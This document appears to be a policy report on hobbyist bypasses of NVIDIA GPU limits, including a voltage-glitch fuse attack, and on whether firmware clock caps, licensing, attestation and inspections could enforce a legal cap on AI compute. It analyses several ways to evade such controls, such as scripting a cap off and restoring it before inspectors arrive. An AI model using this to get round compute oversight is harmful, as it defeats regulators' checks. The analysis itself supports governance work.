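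A free program called CMP Unlocker let ordinary owners make the change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that the program raised usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes on one version of the card and from 10 to 40 on the other. Some reports give 80 gigabytes for certain 10-gigabyte cards. At two bytes per parameter, going from 8 to 64 gigabytes raises the largest model the card can hold from 4 billion parameters to 32 billion.

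One user rented eight unlocked cards in July 2026 and posted measurements on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. The 32-bit rate was 12.6 TFLOPS, exactly what the formula gives for 70 blocks, so the software had restored full speed on the working blocks but had not added any. The tensor cores reached 162.7 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, about 80% of the 202 TFLOPS peak for 70 blocks. Krohn's group describes this as the card's full 200 TFLOPS.

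Some limits remained. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers reached only 44 trillion operations per second, nearly four times slower than 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it is twice as fast. King of Computer Media adds that software could only partly speed up the connection to the computer, because NVIDIA had left components off the circuit board. Pry's paper says only that nobody had found a way past the remaining limits, and does not claim that they are secure.

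Buyers valued the change enough to push up prices. King of Computer Media puts second-hand cards at $400 to $500 before the unlock, and Tom's Hardware gives $250 in its August headline. That month, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reported that prices had more than doubled. Buyers took some risk, since nobody had tested the unlocked cards' long-term stability and some sellers were reportedly offering cards that could not be unlocked.

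### The fuses: a physical attack on the same card

Owners generally treated fuses as final until 10 November 2026, when an engineer who writes as Kate published a way to change the chip's fuses. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, Kate (2026) used voltage fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's supply voltage very briefly to cause a useful error.

An undervolt can fail because a circuit without enough voltage gives a wrong result, and an attacker can exploit the same effect by timing a voltage drop. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, explains that the GA100 has 16,384 fuses and that a controller reads their protection settings as the card starts. If the voltage drops at the right moment, the controller misreads those settings and lets the attacker write to fuses that it should protect.

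This let Kate enable between 120 and 126 processor blocks, depending on the chip, which is more than NVIDIA enables on an A100. Nine of ten 8-gigabyte cards turned out to have 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the tenth had 64. Kate also restored NVLink and the fast connection to the computer, though Antipov notes that NVLink required further changes to the board and bypassing a firmware check.

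| Feature (8-gigabyte version) | As sold | After the software unlock | After the physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 64–80 GB |
| Working blocks | 70 | 70, judging by measured speed | 120–126 |
| 32-bit multiply-add | 0.39 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS | 22.8 TFLOPS |
| NVLink | Off | Off | On, with further work |

In Kate's headline benchmark, an unlocked card reached 85.9 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, 18% more than the 72.5 TFLOPS of an ordinary A100. Most of the difference comes from the unlocked card having 124 blocks, 15% more than the A100's 108.

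The 18% gain rests on one benchmark, as Amir (2026) stresses in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, and does not mean the card is 18% faster at AI. The benchmark appears to use the general-purpose arithmetic units, while tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in training and prefill. An A100's tensor cores peak at about 312 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, more than four times the figure in the test. Extra blocks should speed up tensor-core work too, but a power limit could reduce the gain. Kate ran two common programs for serving language models on the unlocked memory, so the card works for real AI tasks.

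The circuit board used in the attack costs about $8 to $10, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. The owner also has to solder wires to the card. Kate estimates that each card takes 1 to 48 hours of repeated attempts, according to Ernicke in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. The changes are permanent, and a mistake can leave the card unusable.

The reward is large compared with the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* compares a $2,500 mining card with a $20,000 A100. An operator with hundreds of cards could try the hack on many at once, because each card needs only a cheap board and some soldering.

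### Did firmware or fuses hold the limits?

Accounts disagree about what restricted the CMP 170HX. Krohn's group installed the card's VBIOS on an engineering sample of the A100, and the limits appeared there too. The group concluded that firmware, not fuses or permanent defects, limited the card's computing power and memory. Tom's Hardware also attributes the limits to firmware, but Kate and King of Computer Media attribute them to fuses.

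The two accounts are consistent if fuses store the limits and signed firmware applies them. King of Computer Media describes the design this way, and adds that code at the most trusted level can override some fuse values while the card is running. Software that took over this code could therefore lift the limits on multiply-add and most of the memory without changing the fuses.

Krohn's experiment is consistent with this. It shows that the mining card's firmware can impose the limits on a chip that did not leave the factory as a mining card, but not that the fuses on a real CMP 170HX are blank. Owners gained the extra processor blocks and the last 16 gigabytes of memory only after Kate's attack, which suggests that these did depend on the fuses.

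Defects or marketing may explain why NVIDIA disabled so much of the chip. Tom's Hardware says NVIDIA used chips that were defective or missed the A100's quality standard. Ernicke thinks Kate's results cannot show whether defects or marketing explain the limits on any one card. Nine of the ten cards had 80 gigabytes of working memory, so defects can hardly be the main reason for an 8-gigabyte limit, but all ten cards came from one person's sample.

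### Why a blown fuse should only restrict

Since nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, Kate argues that blowing one should always make a chip more restricted. An attacker able to blow fuses could then disable more of the chip but not enable anything.

NVIDIA did not follow this rule everywhere. Kate found several functions on its chips where blowing another fuse gives the owner more access, so a flaw in the fuse controller became a way to unlock the card.

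The rule would not stop every attack on fuses. A voltage disturbance can make a chip misread its fuses. If an intact fuse means "allowed", a chip that misreads them all as intact will allow everything until the next restart. A designer can guard against this, and against someone blowing more fuses, by storing each setting as a pair of opposite bits. If both fuses in a pair are blown, or both read as intact, the combination is invalid and the chip can refuse to start.

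### NVIDIA's responses and current data-centre chips

As of early December, NVIDIA does not appear to have published a fix for any of the 2026 bypasses. Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the fuse attack before publishing, and says another researcher had independently found the same flaw. The developer of the VBIOS loading tools expects NVIDIA to block them in a future driver.

An update would help in some of these cases more than others. New GSP firmware could reject edited VBIOS tables and excessive power settings, but it comes with the driver, so an owner can avoid it by keeping the old driver. The chip will keep running the signed program with the buffer overflow unless it can reject old versions, and owners of a discontinued mining card have no reason to install an update that makes the chip reject them. The flaw in the fuse controller is in the silicon, so a complete fix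 probably requires a new chip.

The A100 is probably vulnerable to the fuse attack, because Kate attributes the flaw to the GA100 chip, which both products use. An A100 owner might be able to enable some of the 20 blocks that NVIDIA leaves off. If 126 blocks work, this would raise arithmetic throughput by at most about 17%, which is a small gain for risking a $20,000 card. The gain would be much larger if a regulator had used fuses to cut those cards to 30 blocks.

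Newer data-centre chips use a dedicated security processor to start up. In *gpu*, a Linux driver change, NVIDIA engineer Hubbard (2026) states that this processor takes over the role of SEC2, the Falcon processor that runs the older start-up program on Ampere GPUs. According to Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell do not run that program. The software attack on the CMP 170HX should therefore not work on an H100 unless someone finds a new flaw.

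The newer code may still contain similar mistakes. King of Computer Media reports that Pry's paper raises this concern about the H100 and Blackwell, whose confidential-computing features depend on trusted firmware. The paper recommends that buyers ask vendors for a security analysis that covers data copied directly into the processor's memory, because ordinary analysis tools can miss such copies.

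There is no well-known case of anyone using these methods to remove a limit from an H100, H200 or Blackwell data-centre GPU. But some of the weaknesses extend beyond gaming cards. The VBIOS loading tool worked on a workstation card, and altered resistors would cause false readings on any board that measures current through them. The lack of a public case may be partly because owners have little to gain, since NVIDIA already sells these GPUs close to their full speed.

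### The bypasses by layer

| Layer | What owners did | Reported gain | Cost and risk | Could NVIDIA fix cards already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of signed image | Installed another card's VBIOS | RTX 2080 Ti from about 300 to 380 W | Free; some outputs may stop working | Only if the chip can reject images for other models |
| Current sensor | Altered the measuring resistors | 50% more power if resistance falls by a third (calculated) | Work on the circuit board; possible damage | No, but an outside meter can detect it |
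| Loading path | Had the driver load an edited VBIOS | RTX 5090 from 600 to 700 W, and 800 W in a test | Free; connector may overheat | Probably, for owners who update |
| Driver settings | Set separate core and memory limits | RTX 5080 from 450 to nearly 680 W | Free; connector may overheat | Probably, for owners who update |
| Unprotected speed setting | Restored full-speed tensor arithmetic | RTX 3090 Ti from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS | Free; developers disagree about damage | Unclear |
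| Secure processor | Exploited a mistake in signed code | CMP 170HX from 0.39 to 12.6 TFLOPS and from 8 to 64 GB | Free; long-term stability unknown | Only by blocking the old signed program |
| Fuses | Disturbed the voltage at start-up | CMP 170HX from 70 to 120–126 blocks and up to 80 GB | About $10, soldering and up to 48 hours; may ruin the card | Probably not |

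## Could power and clock limits enforce a legal cap on AI compute rate?

Power and clock limits could help enforce a legal cap, but not in their present form, because a GPU's owner can raise them to the factory maximum. The chip maker would have to move the limit into firmware or hardware that the owner cannot change, and inspectors would need a way to check it. Few proposals for controls built into AI chips would limit speed. Most concern whether a chip may run or how much computation it may do in total.

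A rate cap would be a new kind of law. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, and none attaches an obligation to running the model afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list two proposed caps, Aguirre's 10²⁰ operations per second and a stricter 10¹⁹, which is the combined peak rate of about 10,000 H100s.

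### What changes when the limit binds the owner

Today's limits serve the owner, so the driver lets anyone with administrator rights change them. Under a legal cap, the administrator works for the party that the limit restrains. The GPU maker or a regulator would therefore have to set the ceiling, and the driver could let administrators set limits below it but never above it.

NVIDIA could probably do this with its existing design, because signed firmware on the GPU already carries out the driver's clock requests. Suppose NVIDIA released H100 firmware that refused any core clock above 495 MHz. By the peak-rate formula, the chip could then do at most:

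132 × 4,096 × 495 million = 268 TFLOPS

That is 27% of its rated speed. A clock ceiling suits this purpose better than a power limit because altering a sensor or undervolting the GPU can't raise it. However, much of decode would still run at full speed under a clock ceiling.

The owner must also be unable to reinstall the old firmware, which has a valid signature and no cap. The usual defence is a minimum version number held in secure memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025) call this rollback protection in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. NVIDIA would have to block every uncapped firmware image that the chip would otherwise accept.

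Rollback protection does nothing until the capped firmware has run once, and an owner could decline to install that firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests making updates compulsory by having a security processor stop the chip unless it receives new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would also get security fixes onto chips whose owners would rather keep the flaw. It works only on chips that already contain such a processor or firmware, so other GPUs would need a legal order to update and an inspection to confirm the update.

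A cap also depends on what the chip does when it receives no instructions. An NVIDIA GPU returns to its default power limit after a restart, which is usually the fast setting. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any command to stop. They argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. A speed limit could work the same way, with the chip starting at a low speed and speeding up only while it holds a valid licence.

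Even a perfect power or clock limit applies to only one chip, and an operator can make up the lost throughput by adding more chips, so the law would also have to count chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a cap on an owner's combined hardware. A cap of 5,000 TFLOPS would allow five H100s or 16 A100s.

### Proposals for controls built into chips

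*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current operating licence, where the rules required one. The licence would determine whether the chip could run, but would not limit its power, clock speed or operations per second.

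CNAS warns that commercial versions of this technology are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. In the meantime, it recommends making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent mark that inspectors can find.

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report on hardware controls describes a licensing scheme that comes closer to a speed limit. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) restate the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*; Kulp was also the RAND report's first author. A licence grants the chip a fixed amount of work, and a meter counts the work done. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

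Possible meters include energy and clock cycles, whose rates are restricted by a GPU's power and clock limits. O'Gara and colleagues report that Petrie argues for clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track, carry less risk of tampering and roughly follow the number of operations in training. If an owner undervolts a GPU, as some already do, and cuts the energy of each cycle by 18%, a budget in joules allows up to 22% more cycles, while a budget in cycles allows the same number as before. However, a cycle counter cannot distinguish a GPU that is waiting for data from one whose tensor cores are fully busy.

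A budget limits total work, and limits the rate only on average. Holding an H100 to a quarter of its top clock over a day means licensing about 43 trillion cycles:

0.25 × 1.98 billion × 86,400 seconds = 43 trillion

The owner could spend them all in six hours at full speed and leave the chip idle for the other 18. Smaller licences would work more like a true rate limit, but chip owners would have to renew them more often.

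O'Gara and colleagues describe licences with a signature to prevent forgery, a rising serial number to prevent reuse, and a device number to stop one licence from working on many chips. Tampering with the meter or disabling the throttle is harder to prevent. Much chip security was designed to protect users' data from outsiders, but here the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip.

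*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes having firmware or hardware count operations directly and impose a shutdown or "severe slowdowns" once the licensed budget runs out. A physical attack on one critical point can defeat a mechanism that relies on firmware, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check for authorisation separately. Disturbing one controller, as Kate did on the CMP 170HX, would presumably leave most of the blocks working.

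Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these designs. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. Petrie and colleagues describe rules on the total computation used to train a model, the training data, the size of a cluster and where a model may run. The owner could not remove these rules, and changing them could require the agreement of several governments. The design would be open source because buyers may distrust a chip that somebody else can restrict.

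The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues describe could enforce a cap on operations per second, because the design calls for counting operations and for accurate timekeeping. Their main rules do not include limits on power or clock speed. Petrie and Aarne use power only as a measurement, to check whether the other readings are plausible.

The flexHEG papers set the highest standard for tamper resistance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even with sophisticated physical tools, without permanently disabling the device. If someone opened the enclosure, the chip would erase its secret keys and could also blow many microscopic fuses to make itself useless.

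Such enclosures exist for small security devices. Petrie and Aarne found only four of these devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and an AI accelerator gives off far more heat than they do. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware changes would be much faster but would rely on whatever security the chip already has. Petrie and Aarne named voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on signature checks, and more than a year later Kate used a similar method on NVIDIA's fuses.

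*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) is the only one of these proposals that includes a design for the speed limit itself. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running the matrix multiplications of language models. In each test, they cut one resource to an eighth or raised one delay eightfold, then measured how much performance fell.

| What the limit acts on | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
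|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared (L2) cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each block's own fast memory | 63% | 17% |
| Clock of the links across the chip | 87% | 59% |
| Clock of the main memory | 60% | 68% |

Ma and Forzani consider clock reduction effective but coarse, because it slows everything on the chip. They prefer the first four methods, which affect other parts of the system less. Adding delay to the L2 cache is especially interesting for a legal cap because it slows the decode phase, which a core-clock lock often fails to do. Combining it with a smaller cache would slow both phases.

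Each method needs little extra circuitry, roughly 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer. The slowest limit reached its full effect after 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at 1,410 MHz. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.) These results come from a simulator, and no GPU on sale contains the circuits. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker with physical access cannot alter the chip, and they hide the controls from all software. A similar assumption proved wrong for NVIDIA's fuse controller.

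Speed limits are rare in plans for international agreements too. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such plans and found that two restricted operation rate or number precision, while seven included on-site inspectors.

### The performance threshold in US export rules

The United States already uses a legal performance threshold to decide which AI chips companies may export without a licence. The first version, from October 2022, covered powerful chips whose links to other chips could carry, or could be programmed to carry, at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and said customers could not program it to exceed the limit.

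Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) reports that chip designers in China were also reducing speeds to stay under the threshold. Some engineers complained that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the test based on links and adopted a measure called total processing performance:

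total processing performance = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and operations skipped because of zeros do not count. A chip that handles several number formats is rated by the one that gives the highest score. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic tend to give the same score, about 15,800 for an H100.

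A score of 4,800 brings any chip under the rule, including one made for games. (Lower thresholds apply to data-centre chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.) NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has 128 processor blocks, each of which performs 1,024 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and an advertised clock of 2.52 GHz:

128 × 1,024 × 2.52 billion = 330 TFLOPS, and 330 × 16 = about 5,285

This was too high for sale in China without a licence. In December 2023, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090D for that market with 114 blocks and the same advertised clock. The same calculation gives 294 TFLOPS and a score of about 4,707, which is 2% under the threshold. NVIDIA also lowered the power limit from 450 to 425 W, which has no effect on the score.

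The 4090D stays below the 4,800 threshold only while its clock stays below 2.57 GHz, 50 MHz above the advertised figure. GeForce cards often exceed their advertised clock without the owner changing any settings, and a modest overclock raises it further. At 2.83 GHz, a 4090D has the same peak rate as an RTX 4090 at its advertised clock. Exceeding 4,800 this way does not break the rule, which treats the highest rate the manufacturer advertises as the card's highest theoretical rate. The threshold is used to classify a product before sale and does not limit how the buyer runs it.

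The 2023 definition does not mention limits that firmware could lift. Its phrase about the highest theoretical rate might cover a fast chip slowed by firmware, but its assumption about advertised figures suggests otherwise. The difference matters for the CMP 170HX, which scores about 3,200 with its 70 working blocks and between 5,500 and 5,800 with the 120 to 126 blocks that Kate enabled.

The rule handled another removable limit better. GeForce cards did some 16-bit arithmetic at half speed until developers removed that restriction in 2026. The RTX 4090's score was already based on the faster mode, so the score did not change. A legal cap could likewise rate each chip by what its working circuits can do, lowering the rating only for limits that the maker has shown to be permanent.

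The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that consumer GPUs are largely exempt from the controls, even though some are suitable for AI work. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes exempting chips from new export restrictions if they have specified security features. Manufacturers would then have an incentive to build in the kind of protection that a speed cap needs.

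### How an inspector could check a limit

Attestation lets an inspector check a GPU's firmware remotely. The inspector sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report that contains the number and identifies its firmware, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the firmware with an approved list. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks on AI chips, says that modern GPUs already support attestation and that major cloud providers use it.

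If the approved firmware contains the speed ceiling, a valid report is good evidence that the ceiling is in force. If an administrator sets the ceiling through the driver, the report would have to include that setting too, and inspectors would need fresh reports often enough to notice a change.

Attestation does not detect tampering that leaves the firmware it identifies unchanged, such as an altered current sensor and probably an attack like the software unlock of the CMP 170HX. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential-computing system, which relies on attestation, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They also note that software attestation can verify how a chip was used but cannot stop its owner from running something else.

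A timed test workload checks speed directly. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows each takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 held to 495 MHz needs at least 33 milliseconds to do this, while one at its full rated speed needs about 9. If the multiplication finishes in 20 milliseconds, the cap is not working.

A result within the cap proves much less, because an owner who has removed the cap can lock the clock during the test and release it afterwards. Inspectors could make this harder by testing without warning, or by taking randomly chosen GPUs, installing their own software and trying to exceed the limit with full administrator rights. They would need separate tests for arithmetic and memory speed. In a remote test, they would also have to check that the answer came from the GPU in question and not from several GPUs sharing the work.

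The readings of an external power meter are hard to falsify from inside the server. But Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, cautions that power consumption alone indicates little about how much useful work is done. An undervolted GPU does the same arithmetic for less power, and the meter cannot show that the amount of arithmetic is unchanged.

A meter reading also doesn't show how many chips a site is running. A site that supplies 1 MW to GPUs like the imaginary 700 W board used earlier could run about 1,429 of them at full power, or about 2,857 at 350 W and 75% speed. The second arrangement would do 50% more computation at the same meter reading. To estimate the site's maximum rate from the meter, an inspector would have to know the number of chips and assume the most efficient settings available.

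| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which firmware the GPU is running | Altered sensors, hijacked firmware, chips the owner hides |
| Timed test | That a GPU can exceed the cap | A cap that the owner lifts after the test |
| Power meter | The true power draw | Undervolting, the number of chips, the kind of work |
| Physical inspection | Altered boards and the number of chips on site | Software changes that leave no mark |

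The checks work better together. For example, an owner who fakes a slow test result would still have to explain why the GPUs draw more power the rest of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that combines most of these methods with permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, network traffic measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads. If doubts remain, the inspectors can cut the power to the whole building, which does not depend on any chip's firmware.

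These checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s or 10¹⁹ operations per second. A hidden site that broke the stricter of the proposed caps would therefore be near the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Records help supplement satellite detection. Epoch AI, a research institute, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

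### What the hobbyist record shows

One argument against relying on these limits is that they have often failed. Owners have got past checks in drivers, firmware and fuses, often with little money and no inside help. Once somebody publishes a software bypass, everyone else can copy it for free. Petrie and Aarne see a similar danger in designs that rely on secret firmware, because one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the version that unlocks every device.

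Breaking a legal cap would also yield much more than the few per cent that most overclockers gained. Removing a quarter-speed cap from one GPU adds as much computation as buying three more capped GPUs. With A100s at $20,000 each, that is worth up to $60,000, while the circuit board for Kate's attack costs about $10.

The lack of a well-known bypass on the H100 is therefore weak evidence that its firmware would protect a cap.

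Defenders of on-chip limits can answer that hobbyists risked only a dead card and a void warranty. Nobody inspected their computers, and they could publish their methods. A large AI company has auditors, cloud contracts, suppliers and many employees who might report a violation. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that breaking rules on AI development would require tampering with many chips, and that national intelligence agencies would be looking for signs of it.

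If tampering leaves a visible mark, inspecting a small random sample of GPUs is likely to catch any tampering that adds much throughput. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs capped at a quarter of full speed and secretly uncaps a tenth of them, which raises its total throughput by 30%. An inspector who opens 50 GPUs at random has only a 0.5% chance of missing every altered one (0.9⁵⁰). If the company uncaps only 1% of its GPUs, the chance of missing every altered one rises to 60%, but the company gains only 3% in throughput.

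This argument is much weaker for software bypasses. The VBIOS loading tool of 2026 changed nothing on the card, so opening the case would not reveal its use. One script could also remove the cap from all 10,000 GPUs at once and restore it before inspectors visit. To detect this kind of bypass, they would depend on surprise tests, continuous power records and attestation that the bypass did not also defeat.

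The record of past bypasses also overstates how easily limits on current data-centre chips could be bypassed. Most bypasses were on consumer cards or on designs from 2021 or earlier, and the H100 and its successors start up differently. Some famous bypasses, such as the flashing tools of 2023, also did less than they seemed to. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found that an early claim about bypassing the mining limiter was false.

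How much security a cap needs depends on whom it restrains. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from CNAS. In the mildest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In the middle one, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In the most hostile, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

A company under domestic regulation usually falls into one of the first two settings. Petrie and Aarne suggest that limited hardware security may be enough there, because a major effort to defeat the controls would be hard to hide. A clock ceiling in signed firmware, with rollback protection and unannounced inspections, is a reasonable candidate, though nobody has tested one against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

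A government that openly breaks an agreement belongs in the third setting, where detection alone will not stop it. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the systems itself. Such a state would also have physical control of the chips and as much time as it wanted to defeat on-chip limits. The flexHEG designs are meant to counter this threat by making a chip destroy itself when someone tampers with it. No power or clock limit on a current GPU does this.

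Inspectors would probably never visit someone who owns a few gaming cards, and free bypass tools would spread among such owners as they have before. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, because the most powerful models need far more computation than scattered cards provide. The exemption would have to end at some number of cards, since a company could otherwise fill a data centre with exempt cards.
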